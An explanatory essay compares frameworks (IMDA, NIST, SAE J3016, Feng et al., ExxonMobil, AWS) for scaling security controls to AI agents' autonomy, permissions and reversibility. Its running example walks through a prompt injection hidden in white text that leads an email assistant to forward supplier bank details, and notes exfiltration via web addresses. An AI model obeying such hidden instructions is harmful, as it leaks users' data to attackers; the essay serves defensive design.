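# Matching security controls to the autonomy of AI agents

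## Why an agent's autonomy matters to its security

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through tools. It may search a mailbox, change a customer record, run code or pay an invoice. Since 2025, much of the security guidance for agents has been based on the idea that an agent needs stronger controls the more it is allowed to do without a human, the more systems it can reach and the harder its actions are to undo. A control is a measure that prevents, limits, detects or corrects harm, such as an access rule, a log or a sandbox (a closed environment where code cannot affect other systems). Companies, industry bodies and governments have turned this idea into scales of autonomy, lists of risk factors and rules about access.

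### The parts of an agent

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) starts with the parts an agent shares with a simpler application. A language model takes in text and produces text. Instructions set the agent's role and limits, usually in text that the developer places before every conversation. Memory holds information from earlier sessions or outside sources.

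An agent acts through tools, which are functions that write to files and databases, control devices or make payments. The model produces text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software around the model, not the model itself, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then produces the next step, and the loop repeats until the task ends or a limit stops it.

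Permissions determine what a tool call can do. A mail tool may have permission to read one folder, or to read, send and delete everything in the account. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, a proposal from the head of the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), describes an approval gate as a technical component that intercepts every proposed action and forwards only those that a human has approved. An instruction telling the model to ask first is not a gate, because the model may fail to follow it. Reavis makes the same point about access, writing that a policy restricting an agent to development systems does not protect production if the agent has working access to it.

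### One malicious email, with and without a gate

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to go through the morning's messages and answer the routine ones. The assistant can search the mailbox, read messages and send mail from the employee's account. An attacker has sent one of the messages, which contains an ordinary question about a delivery date. Below the question, the attacker has added an instruction in white text on a white background to find the latest message about supplier bank details and forward it to an outside address.

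This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads. It works because the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the attacker's paragraph all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which of them has authority. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes a real case that the firm Pillar Security disclosed in March 2025, in which hidden Unicode characters in configuration files manipulated the output of the coding assistants Copilot and Cursor.

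Suppose the injection succeeds, but the deployer (the organisation that configures the agent and puts it to use) has placed an approval gate on outgoing mail. The model calls the search tool and finds the message with the bank details. It then calls the send tool with the attacker's address. The gate holds that call and shows the employee the recipient and the text. The employee doesn't recognise the recipient and rejects the message.

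Now the deployer removes the approval step, and changes nothing else, because the employee was approving two hundred replies a day. The same paragraph arrives, the model produces the same two tool calls, and the agent sends the email within seconds. The employee finds out from the sent folder, if at all, and by then nobody can recall the message from the stranger's server.

The added autonomy took away the human's chance to stop the action before it had an effect. It did not make the model easier to fool or give the assistant access to new data, and sent emails were already permanent.

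The gate also offered only limited protection. The search ran before any human review, so the bank details were already in the text the model was working on. If the assistant can also open web pages, the attacker could have asked it to open one whose address contains the stolen details, and a gate on outgoing mail would not have stopped that. Someone who approves two hundred drafts a day may also well approve the malicious one. IMDA warns of this automation bias, a tendency to trust an automated system too readily, and advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. It also accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, which gives deployers a reason to remove gates.

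Narrower permissions also protect the mailbox. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *least privilege* applies the rule both to users and to the processes that act for them. If the assistant only drafts replies for the employee to send, it does not need the send tool. Without that tool, the bank details cannot leave by email unless the employee sends them.

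### Autonomy, permission scope and reversibility

The example contains three variables that are easy to confuse. Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a human's approval or direction. Permission scope is the systems, data and operations that the agent is able and allowed to use (IMDA calls this "action-space" and Amazon calls it "agency"). Reversibility is whether anyone can undo an action's effects, and how much effort or money that would take.

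Autonomy, permission scope and reversibility can each change while the other two stay the same. Removing the gate from the email assistant changed only its autonomy. If an agent that reschedules meetings without asking gets access to a whole department's calendars instead of one employee's, only its permission scope changes. It still acts without asking, and a colleague can still move any given meeting back. If an agent deletes old files from one folder without asking, and the storage system keeps deleted files for thirty days, a user can undo a mistake in a few clicks. Turning that feature off changes only reversibility, because the same mistake becomes permanent while the agent stays the same.

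The separation is not perfect. Repairing a department's calendars takes longer than repairing one person's, so a wider permission scope makes reversal take more work overall, even when each action stays reversible. Autonomy is also not a single quantity, since in IMDA's account it depends on both how much latitude the instructions leave and how much a human is involved. It is not obvious whether an agent that follows a detailed written procedure with no approvals is more autonomous than one that makes its own plan but needs approval at every step.

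Reavis acknowledges that autonomy alone does not determine risk, since the same level of autonomy is more dangerous when an agent handles financial transactions than when its actions are easy to reverse. Liu and colleagues account for this by rating an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, system reach and reversibility. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so an agent that needs human approval for every action is still high-risk if those actions are irreversible. This rule prevents one severe hazard from being averaged out, but a security team cannot tell from the tier alone which dimension put the agent there.

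### Rating a system by the harm of a failure

Letting the worst score decide is an old practice in computer security. US federal agencies follow it for all but national security systems, under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. An agency asks what harm would follow if a system lost confidentiality (someone reads data without authorisation), integrity (someone alters or destroys data without authorisation) or availability (users cannot reach the data or the system). It rates each loss low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic, which includes loss of life.

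One of NIST's worked examples is a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system holds live sensor data, for which a loss of integrity or availability would have a high impact, and routine administrative records, which rate low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each of these three objectives, the system takes the highest rating of any information in it, which NIST calls the high water mark. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because a breach could also expose information about the system itself.

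A single high rating makes the whole system high-impact, and the impact level determines its baseline, a ready-made set of controls from NIST's catalogue SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out the low, moderate and high baselines. All three include event logging. The moderate and high baselines also include least privilege, and only the high baseline includes penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An agency may then add or remove controls, which NIST calls tailoring, if it records a defensible reason.

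Many proposals for agents aim to work the way FIPS 199 does, with a short assessment that sets a level and a level that determines a list of controls. But FIPS 199 doesn't consider autonomy. In a footnote, NIST acknowledges that running programs, which would include agents, also need protection and could be categorised too. It leaves them out for simplicity, assuming that the information in a system already determines the worst-case impact. An agency can therefore add an agent to its mail system and let it send mail unsupervised without changing the system's rating, because the mailboxes hold the same information as before.

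The rating is defensible as an estimate of worst-case harm. Removing a gate mostly makes the harm more likely, and NIST tells agencies to combine the rating with information about threats and vulnerabilities. The baselines are the problem. The low baseline omits least privilege, which protected more dependably against the injected email. NIST also built the baselines without assuming that insider threats exist, and expects organisations that face them to need extra controls. A hijacked agent is much like an insider because it acts with valid credentials. Agencies can close both gaps by tailoring the baselines, and NIST has begun work on control overlays for AI, which are adapted sets of these controls.

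### Scales of automation

The levels come from research on how people and machines divide work. Liu and colleagues trace them to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. Its scale runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the machine does the entire task. Sheridan and Verplank used the scale to describe a designer's options. They judged that fully autonomous undersea robots were not yet available, and favoured modest computer aids, with people keeping the higher-level planning and decisions. The military later criticised scales of this kind after trying to use them.

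The best-known scale today is for driving. It appears in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016. SAE is an association of engineers in the vehicle industries. The scale's six levels differ in who performs each part of the driving task.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding to the road | Taking over after a failure | Operating conditions |
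|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user who stands ready | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A level describes a driving feature while it is on, not the whole car. The same car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and it runs at Level 0 when the driver switches everything off. A rating from Level 1 to Level 4 is incomplete without the conditions the manufacturer designed the feature for, such as road type, speed and weather. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached Level 4 decades ago, but a Level 3 feature for open roads in mixed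 traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

SAE International describes its levels of driving automation as "nominal, rather than ordinal", so Level 4 is neither better nor more sophisticated than Level 3. The levels still have a kind of order, because each step up gives the system more of the driving task or, at Level 5, lifts the limits on where it can drive. But the number is not a rating of merit or safety. SAE imposes no requirements through the levels, and it rejects the inference that a feature is unsafe because it falls short of the definition of Level 4.

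Regulators and manufacturers can attach requirements for controls and oversight to the levels in J3016, and SAE hoped the levels would give them a useful framework for doing so, but the standard itself sets no such requirements. Reavis, who models a scale for agents on J3016, nonetheless admires it for increasing controls and oversight with the level, so that a Level 2 vehicle needs less rigorous validation than a Level 4 one.

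According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could determine a feature's level, and the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. A person who falls asleep at the wheel while a Level 3 feature drives still has the role of standing ready to take over. This does little harm in a shared vocabulary, but it is more of a problem for security, because by the same logic an employee who clicks "approve" without reading still counts as human oversight.

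Anyone who wants to use levels for agents must therefore settle two questions. The first is whether the definitions can be precise enough that two assessors would give the same agent the same level, and that the level would determine which controls the agent must have, even though agents at the same level can differ in permission scope and reversibility. The second is who sets the level. A carmaker fixes a feature's level when designing it, and the driver decides only whether to switch the feature on. By contrast, the email assistant's approval gate was a setting that the customer turned off after the product was built.

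## Levels set by the user's role, and ExxonMobil's levels of permission

Autonomy levels can describe what the user still has to do rather than how advanced the agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to run without its user's involvement. It names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

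The user in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist agent's user. An agent that needs its user's approval for every action may therefore still run without any human approval.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues take one agent through all five levels to show that the level can change while everything else stays the same. The agent has a model that can operate a graphical interface, tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and a computer it shares with the user. At every level, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

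| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent must stop for the user | Controls the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | User | User, with the agent doing subtasks on request | Before any action the user has not requested or approved | Planning by the user; a request or approval before actions |
| 2, collaborator | User and agent | Both, in parallel | When the user takes over a task | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
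| 3, consultant | Agent, with the user's comments | Agent | When it needs the user's expertise or preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval |
| 4, approver | Agent | Agent | At an obstacle it cannot resolve, or before a consequential action | Approval requests for consequential actions; conditions the user can adjust |
| 5, observer | Agent | Agent | Only when the user shuts it down | Emergency off switch |

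At Level 1 the user decides to begin with a web search. The agent suggests queries, summarises reports on request and offers code completions once the user opens an editor. At Level 2 the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the work, perhaps assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports the problem and the user decides to skip it. The user can also take over any task from the agent, for example if it starts inventing references.

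At Level 3, the user may be unable to take over or edit the agent's work directly. The user comments on the plan and the draft, and the agent makes the changes. The agent also asks which areas of the literature to explore further. A Level 4 agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments. It picks the datasets itself, skips articles it cannot open, and interrupts the user only for things like a password or a sign-off. At Level 5, the agent turns the original request into a finished report, and the user can read the activity log or shut the agent down.

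Levels 3 and 4 differ less than their names suggest. Before writing the report, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, whereas the Level 4 agent proposes a format and asks the user to confirm it. Both agents stop at the same point and wait for the user. The Level 3 agent's question is more open-ended, and this difference affects the user's experience a good deal but has very little effect on security.

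The last column of the table also conflicts with the idea that more autonomy calls for stronger controls. Level 1 requires a request or an approval before the agent acts, while Level 5 requires only an off switch. These controls define the levels rather than address their dangers, and none of them limits which files the agent can open or where it can send data. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and they suggest that a sandbox could justify that level of autonomy. But Level 5 does not require a sandbox, so a security team could not take its list of controls from this table.

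At Level 4, the agent must request approval before consequential actions, but Feng and colleagues leave open how it can reliably identify them. If the deployer lists the consequential actions, ordinary software can enforce the list. If the model decides which actions are consequential, an injected instruction may cause the model to treat forwarding bank details as routine.

### Autonomy as a design decision

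*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mainly argues that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that capability alone does not determine it. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs constantly in the background, processing large numbers of calculations unsupervised.

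Researchers who build benchmarks often define autonomy differently. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex class of tasks that it completes unaided above a set success rate. This level is useful to know, but the definition based on user involvement is better for choosing controls, because the benchmark level doesn't reflect whether a person checks the agent's actions. For example, if a deployer puts an approval gate on the email assistant's outgoing mail, the assistant's level stays the same because the gate doesn't change what it could do unaided.

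Autonomy and capability can be chosen separately, but some combinations are much safer than others. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps the five user roles and adds five levels of agency, its term for what an agent can perceive and affect. These levels run from a model that works only on text it has been given, through read-only access to outside sources, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy gives people fewer chances to correct its errors, so it works reliably only if its agency is limited to what the model can handle alone. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to a dashboard can run at high autonomy because it cannot alter any official record, while one that files contracts may need a human to trigger each step.

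Evidence about capability can also limit which design choices are reasonable. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) adapts the user roles to agents that analyse satellite images during disasters, and specifies the evidence required for each level. A Level 1 agent finds images and must report when no suitable image exists. A Level 2 agent drafts products such as flood maps for an analyst to edit, and needs evidence of their accuracy and a map of the uncertainty. The paper concludes that current evidence supports only Levels 1 and 2, partly because nobody has published a trial that replays past disasters or runs such an agent alongside human analysts, but it accepts Level 5 for low-consequence subtasks such as screening out cloudy images. The developer still chooses the level, but needs evidence to justify a higher one, and one system can need different levels for different subtasks.

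### Autonomy certificates

If developers choose how autonomous an agent is, other people need a way to find out what they chose. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. It applies to one technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) in one operating environment. A third party would issue it. This could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation organisation METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

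The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model it on the safety case, which sets out why a system is safe in a particular context. The issuer runs its own private tests, then either grants the certificate or asks for a better agent or a better case. If the developer later changes the specification or the environment, for instance by adding a tool that can edit a database, the certificate needs renewing, though minor changes could get a faster review.

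Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help testers focus on the right parts of an agent. For Levels 4 and 5, testers might concentrate on long-term planning, and for Levels 2 and 3 on the components that decide when to involve the user. They also criticise corporate safety frameworks that treat the ability to complete a task alone as a threshold for danger. For example, a Level 5 agent might generate revenue by itself, while a Level 4 agent fails the same test only because it stops for an approval. If the user can give that approval with one click, the two agents pose similar risks. The criticism is fair, but it also weakens the case for drawing strong conclusions from a Level 4 certificate, because the approval step protects people only if the approver sometimes refuses.

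A certificate would also have to prove that the agent never behaves above its level. Tests can show this fairly well when ordinary software enforces the stops, but it is much harder to show when the stops depend on the model's judgement, as consultation at Level 3 usually does. A Level 3 agent that consulted its user in every test could still skip the consultation after reading a malicious web page. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for granting agents authority, does not count role prompts and instructions as enforceable limits. An issuer could accept only software-enforced stops as evidence, but few Level 3 agents would then qualify.

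### Measuring an agent's level

Reading an agent's code can give a first impression of its autonomy, but Feng and colleagues argue that code does not show how the agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a human or another AI agent is available to help. The evaluator first sets a success threshold and runs the agent on a set of benchmark tasks without help. If the agent reaches the threshold, it is Level 5. If not, the agent repeats the tasks while the helper approves and rejects its actions, as a Level 4 user would. The next round adds the advice and preferences of a Level 3 user, and so on. The helper logs every intervention, and the evaluator uses the log to assign a level once the agent succeeds. Reaching a Level 1 rating takes five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at a guessed level and moving up or down.

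A hypothetical agent might complete 65% of the tasks alone, 74% with approvals and 83% with advice. With a threshold of 80%, it is a Level 3 agent, but with a threshold of 60%, the same agent is Level 5. Harder tasks would also change the rating. Two evaluators could expect to agree only if they used the same tasks and threshold, and Feng and colleagues specify neither.

A deeper problem is that the procedure partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to set aside. It works well for a capable agent with an approval gate. With no user present, the gate holds the action, the agent fails the first round, and it is correctly rated below Level 5. But an incompetent agent that never asks anyone anything is Level 5 by design. It fails the first round because it is bad at the tasks, and the later rounds cannot help because it has no way to accept help. The procedure therefore has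 no sensible rating for an agent that a security team would particularly want to identify.

Counting approvals gives a more exact measure. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use information-flow control, in which software labels data as trusted or untrusted and passes the label on to anything derived from it. A consequential tool call needs a human's approval unless the decision to make it came from trusted data. The paper's first metric is the total number of approvals across all successfully completed tasks. The second, TCR@k, is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each. TCR@0 is the share it completes with no human involvement, and plotting TCR@k against k shows how much the share rises with each additional approval allowed.

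Kolluri and colleagues tested the metrics on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks designed to expose agents to prompt injection. Basic information-flow control cut the number of human approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. They then built Prudentia, an agent that considers the security rules when it plans, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier design with the same protection. These results don't fit a scale on which more autonomy always means more risk, because the agents in these experiments gained autonomy through stronger controls, whose rules replaced some human decisions.

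The approval count also has a weakness, because it can fall while the agent's actions stay the same. Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of giving ten approvals, and the agent does all ten jobs. To vouch for the email safely, the user must notice everything in it, including any white text on a white background. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals under benign conditions and assumed that the user would say yes, so their numbers measure the user's workload, not how well the user would catch an attack.

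In practice, people have mostly assigned the five levels by reading documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shares an author, Feng, with the original levels. It rated 30 widely used products from public information, without experimental testing, and found that most cover a range of levels. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates at Levels 2 to 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, operates at Levels 4 to 5. Within a single chat product, ordinary conversation can be Level 1 while a "deep research" mode runs at Levels 3 to 5.

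Rating whole products naturally produces ranges this wide. Safin and Balta note that adding a fixed checkpoint moves an agent toward Level 4 at that step, and removing one moves it toward Level 5. On this view, each step in a workflow has its own level, so the email assistant could be Level 5 while searching the mailbox and Level 4 while sending. Rating each step is more precise, but a large deployment would need hundreds of ratings.

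The meaning of the top level has also changed as different groups have used it. Feng and colleagues give the Level 5 user only an off switch, while Safin and Balta's Level 5 user monitors the agent and can intervene. Staufer and colleagues rate HubSpot's Breeze agents as Level 5 when they run on automatic triggers, but also list Breeze among four products with no documented way to stop an agent. If the documentation is complete, Breeze lacks the off switch that Feng and colleagues require at Level 5.

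Other groups have nonetheless started to attach consequences to the levels, and Singapore's IMDA uses the user roles in its guidance. In the risk classification by Liu and colleagues, the assessor picks the level that fits best. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium and Level 5 as high. The controls grow with each tier, such as audit logs for low risk, a kill switch and closer monitoring for medium, and outside validation for high. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, list an off switch as a requirement only at Level 5. The mapping from levels to controls depends on the assessor's choice of level, but Liu and colleagues do not ask for an assisted evaluation or any other test to support that choice.

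### ExxonMobil's separate scales for capability and permission

The oil company ExxonMobil published a framework in July 2026 that rates an agent's capability and autonomy on separate scales. The capability level (C1 to C5) describes what the agent is technically able to do, and the allowed autonomy level (A1 to A5) describes what the company permits it to do. ExxonMobil already had a review process for AI systems, but found that the process lacked a clear definition of an agent and a structured way to decide how much autonomy to allow.

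| Step | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise things or do simple reasoning, such as labelling objects in camera images | Reactive execution |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Decision support |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and act on a task that a human defines | Supervised action |
| 4 | Plan and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | Goal-directed autonomy |
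| 5 | Run independently for long periods, monitoring and adapting its own work | Delegated operational authority |

ExxonMobil uses examples to illustrate some of the boundaries between capability levels. An agent that forecasts a market with a single statistical model is C1, and it becomes C2 if it also analyses market sentiment and reasons over internal business knowledge. An agent that can handle the request "analyze this dataset" is C3, and one that can handle "build a market analysis report", finding the data and revising the text itself, is C4. ExxonMobil acknowledges that there is no sharp line between perception and reasoning.

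Reviewers first rate the capability of the whole system rather than of each part, because several simple agents can do together what none of them can do alone. The capability level caps the permission level, so a C3 system may receive at most A3 and a C4 system A4.

Next, the reviewers decide how far below the cap the agent should stay. In ExxonMobil's two published deployments, this depended on whether people could check the agent's output against an independent source of truth, whether they could reverse its actions, how long its chains of reasoning were and how bad a failure would be. The reviewers also considered the organisation's readiness, including its systems for undoing changes. Engineers then build in safeguards that keep the agent at its permitted level. The company can later raise or lower the permission without rating the capability again, for example after improving its rollback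 systems or if operating conditions change.

The cap prevents people from trusting an agent with work it cannot do, but it offers little protection against attack. The injected email in the earlier example required an assistant that could search a mailbox and send a message, and any competent C3 agent can do both. As models improve, their capability ratings will rise and so will the cap, so safety will depend increasingly on the judgement about risk.

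### The data-repair system and the oilfield adviser

ExxonMobil collects live sensor data from drilling, and its data-repair system finds and fixes gaps in that data. A supervising agent receives a request in ordinary language, then has one specialised agent locate the gaps, another read the job logs to work out the cause, and another start a repair job. Each specialised agent is C3, and ExxonMobil limits it to three or four steps at a time because language models become unreliable over longer chains. The whole system is C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and coordinates them. Taking the highest rating among the parts, as Liu and colleagues do with risk tiers, would have produced C3.

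The system runs at A3. A human supervisor monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. ExxonMobil decided against A4 because the repairs include backfill jobs, which fill in missing historical data. An unsupervised backfill job can corrupt the data that other systems depend on, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste a great deal of computing power. The company argues for A3 on the grounds that people can check the results against the original data, the reasoning chains are short and the repairs are reversible. Three technical safeguards support the decision. The system passes the requesting user's identity to every tool, enforces a software limit on how many times an agent can loop, and records what happened in a log that nobody can alter.

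The oilfield adviser helps engineers who must review about 20,000 written field reports a year. It queries databases, searches operating procedures, interprets equipment drawings and calculates equipment sizes. ExxonMobil rates it C3, with some signs of C4. It sends each question to a single specialist and does not make its own plan from an open-ended goal. It runs at A2, so it makes recommendations and humans take every consequential decision and action.

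The reasons are similar to those for the data-repair system. There is no independent source of truth for checking the adviser's conclusions, although software tests each reasoning step against fixed rules and physical calculations. A correct reading often depends on an engineer's experience. Most physical actions are also irreversible. For example, nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. ExxonMobil argues that a failure at A2 produces bad advice, which a reviewer can catch. This is a sound reason to withhold the power to act, although it is less certain how much bad advice the reviewer catches, given automation bias and the number of reports.

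### How precise the permission levels are

A higher level on the permission scale does not always let an agent do more. A1 agents execute tasks, A2 agents only advise, and A3 agents act again, under supervision. Older scales avoid this. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studies how much autonomy software developers accept, using a scale adapted from the automation researchers Endsley and Kiris. Its five levels are no AI, AI that suggests, AI whose work takes effect only after a human signs off, AI that acts unless a human vetoes it, and full automation. On this scale, an agent only advises at the second level and acts at every level from the third up.

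ExxonMobil's order makes more sense as a ranking of how much judgement agents exercise. An agent that carries out a fixed response uses less judgement than one that interprets evidence and recommends a course of action. But security depends heavily on what an agent can change. If a company required approval gates only from A3 upward, they would not cover an A1 agent that deletes files on command. A cautious reviewer who moved the oilfield adviser down one more level, from A2 to A1, would put it in a category defined by carrying out actions.

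The same system can have very different levels on the two scales. Software that discards cloudy satellite images unsupervised is Level 5 by user role, because the user has no part in the work, but it could well be A1 by ExxonMobil's definitions, because it reacts to each image in a fixed way.

A3 has a different problem, because ExxonMobil lets an agent qualify in any of three ways: a human approves its actions, someone can undo them, or other measures limit the damage. An email assistant with a gate on outgoing mail could qualify through approval. If the deployer replaced the gate with a daily limit on messages, the injected email would go out, but the assistant could arguably stay at A3 because the limit reduces the damage. A human approves the data-repair system's consequential actions, but a security team could not infer that from the label A3.

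An approver can stop a harmful action before it happens, but reversing the action afterwards depends on somebody noticing the harm. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it.

This complicates ExxonMobil's own example, because the company calls the data repairs reversible but also warns that a bad backfill job can silently corrupt later data. Both can be true, since restoring one table on the day of the error may be easy, while correcting every report and calculation that has used the bad data a month later may not be. If ExxonMobil's supervisors find errors early by checking repairs against the original data, then the repairs are reversible largely because humans supervise them, and reversibility is not a separate reason for allowing the agent to act under supervision.

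The procedure can allow more than one permission level for the same system with the same capability rating. ExxonMobil writes that the data-repair system could run at A2, where it would recommend repairs for people to carry out, instead of A3, where it can change data itself. The company says it could move between the two levels as its confidence and infrastructure develop. It also invites other organisations to use more or fewer levels and to move the boundaries, so A3 may mean different things at different companies.

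ExxonMobil leaves to future work how much level assignments vary across applications and how consistent they are between teams. Disagreement about capability might do little harm, because both systems run one level below their cap. If a second reviewer had rated the oilfield adviser C4 instead of C3, the cap would have risen to A4, but the reasons for A2 would have stayed the same. Disagreement about permission would matter more, because the choice between A2 and A3 decides whether an agent can act. That choice depends on judgements about reversibility and readiness, and ExxonMobil has not yet published any measure of agreement on them.

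## Amazon's four scopes for agent security

ExxonMobil separately rates what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do, and its reviewers then choose safeguards case by case. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, instead sets controls by autonomy level. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which AWS published on 21 November 2025, defines four such levels, called "scopes". A deployer places an agent in one of them and looks up the controls for that scope in a table.

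AWS separates agency (the scope of an agent's permissions) from autonomy because agency needs boundaries and permission systems, while autonomy needs oversight. But it sometimes mixes the two. Its example of full agency is an agent that works out for itself how to reach a goal, which fits AWS's own definition of autonomy.

### The calendar assistant in four scopes

AWS illustrates all four scopes with one assistant. In Scope 1, "no agency", an employee asks the assistant to find a time to meet a colleague. It searches both calendars and suggests the best times, and the employee sets up the meeting by hand. The assistant can only read, and it follows steps that a human fixed in advance.

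In Scope 2, "prescribed agency", the assistant also offers to send the invitation, and sends it once the employee approves. In Scope 3, "supervised agency", the employee asks for a meeting and the assistant books the best slot without checking back. In Scope 4, "full agency", the assistant acts without being asked. Another agent summarises a web conference, and the calendar assistant reads in the summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday. It finds a time that suits all six and books it.

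At Scope 2, the assistant gains permission to send invitations. At Scope 3, it no longer needs approval, but its access stays the same. At Scope 4, it also acts without a human request, based on a summary of what people said in a meeting. An attacker who joined the call could plant an action item in that summary, much as the attacker in the earlier example hid an instruction in an email.

Reversibility hardly changes, since people can usually delete a calendar entry in seconds. But an agent that pays invoices without asking is also in Scope 3, and the scope definitions do not distinguish it from the assistant that books meetings.

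### How a scope selects controls

AWS sorts its controls into six security dimensions. One is identity context, which concerns who is acting and on whose authority. Another is agency perimeters, which are the limits on what the agent may do.

| Scope | Identity context | Agency perimeters |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no agency | Authentication of users and services; read-only access to the few systems the workflow needs | Fixed boundaries, action limits and resource quotas; hard-coded constraints |
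| 2, prescribed agency | Authentication of users and services; identity checks on human approvers | Human approval for changes to boundaries; extra access for a limited time; multi-step validation |
| 3, supervised agency | Authentication of users, services and the agent itself; delegated identity for autonomous actions | Boundaries that adjust during a run; limits on resource use; automated safety checks |
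| 4, full agency | Continuous identity verification; proof of the agent's identity; logins that work across systems | Self-adjusting boundaries; constraints that depend on context; limits that adapt autonomously |

The identity controls mainly address the confused deputy problem, in which a user with few permissions uses an agent with more permissions to do something the user couldn't do directly. For example, a calendar assistant that can read every executive's calendar might tell a junior employee things that the calendar application would have hidden. At Scope 3, the assistant books the meeting in the name of the employee who asked, so its access can be limited to that employee's permissions. At Scope 4, AWS wants the assistant to use the identity of the user who is asking for the meeting, but in AWS's example no user asks. The six participants may have different permissions, and AWS gives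 no rule for choosing whose to use.

The perimeters are written into code at Scope 1, can be changed with human approval at Scope 2, and move while the agent is running at higher scopes. The other four dimensions are data, memory and state protection; audit and logging; controls on the agent and its model; and orchestration, or how agents coordinate tools and other systems. These escalate similarly. For example, logging starts with local activity logs and includes the agent's chain of reasoning by Scope 3.

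A deployer would struggle to use these entries as a list of requirements. They are short labels without tests, so an auditor could not tell how many steps "multi-step validation" needs or what each step should check. It is also unclear whether each scope includes the controls listed for lower scopes. AWS lists user authentication at Scopes 1 to 3 but not at Scope 4, though it surely still expects it there. The hard-coded constraints of Scope 1 are also missing from the higher scopes, and it is much less clear whether AWS expects a Scope 4 agent to keep them.

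### Controls that stay the same at every scope

In *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision*, AWS writes that the agent's access role, private network and encryption do not change between scopes. The access role defines what the agent's code is permitted to do, and AWS's infrastructure enforces it regardless of what text the model produces. At Scope 1, these protections are enough. Scope 2 adds approval gates and tighter limits on the role. Scope 3 adds content filters, threat detection for AI and a way to trace each action to the person behind it. Scope 4 requires all of these controls, plus continuous evaluation and incident procedures written for AI.

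The role's permissions cannot stay exactly the same, because the calendar assistant needs a new permission before it can send invitations. The sensible reading is that every agent needs a restricted role, a separated network and encryption.

AWS makes a broader version of this point in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarizes its 2026 reply to a NIST request for advice on securing agents. The first principle is that secure development practices should cover every component, including the model and its prompts. The second is that traditional security controls still apply in full, and that least privilege is at least as important as before. AWS is therefore stricter at the bottom of its scale than NIST, whose low baseline omits least privilege.

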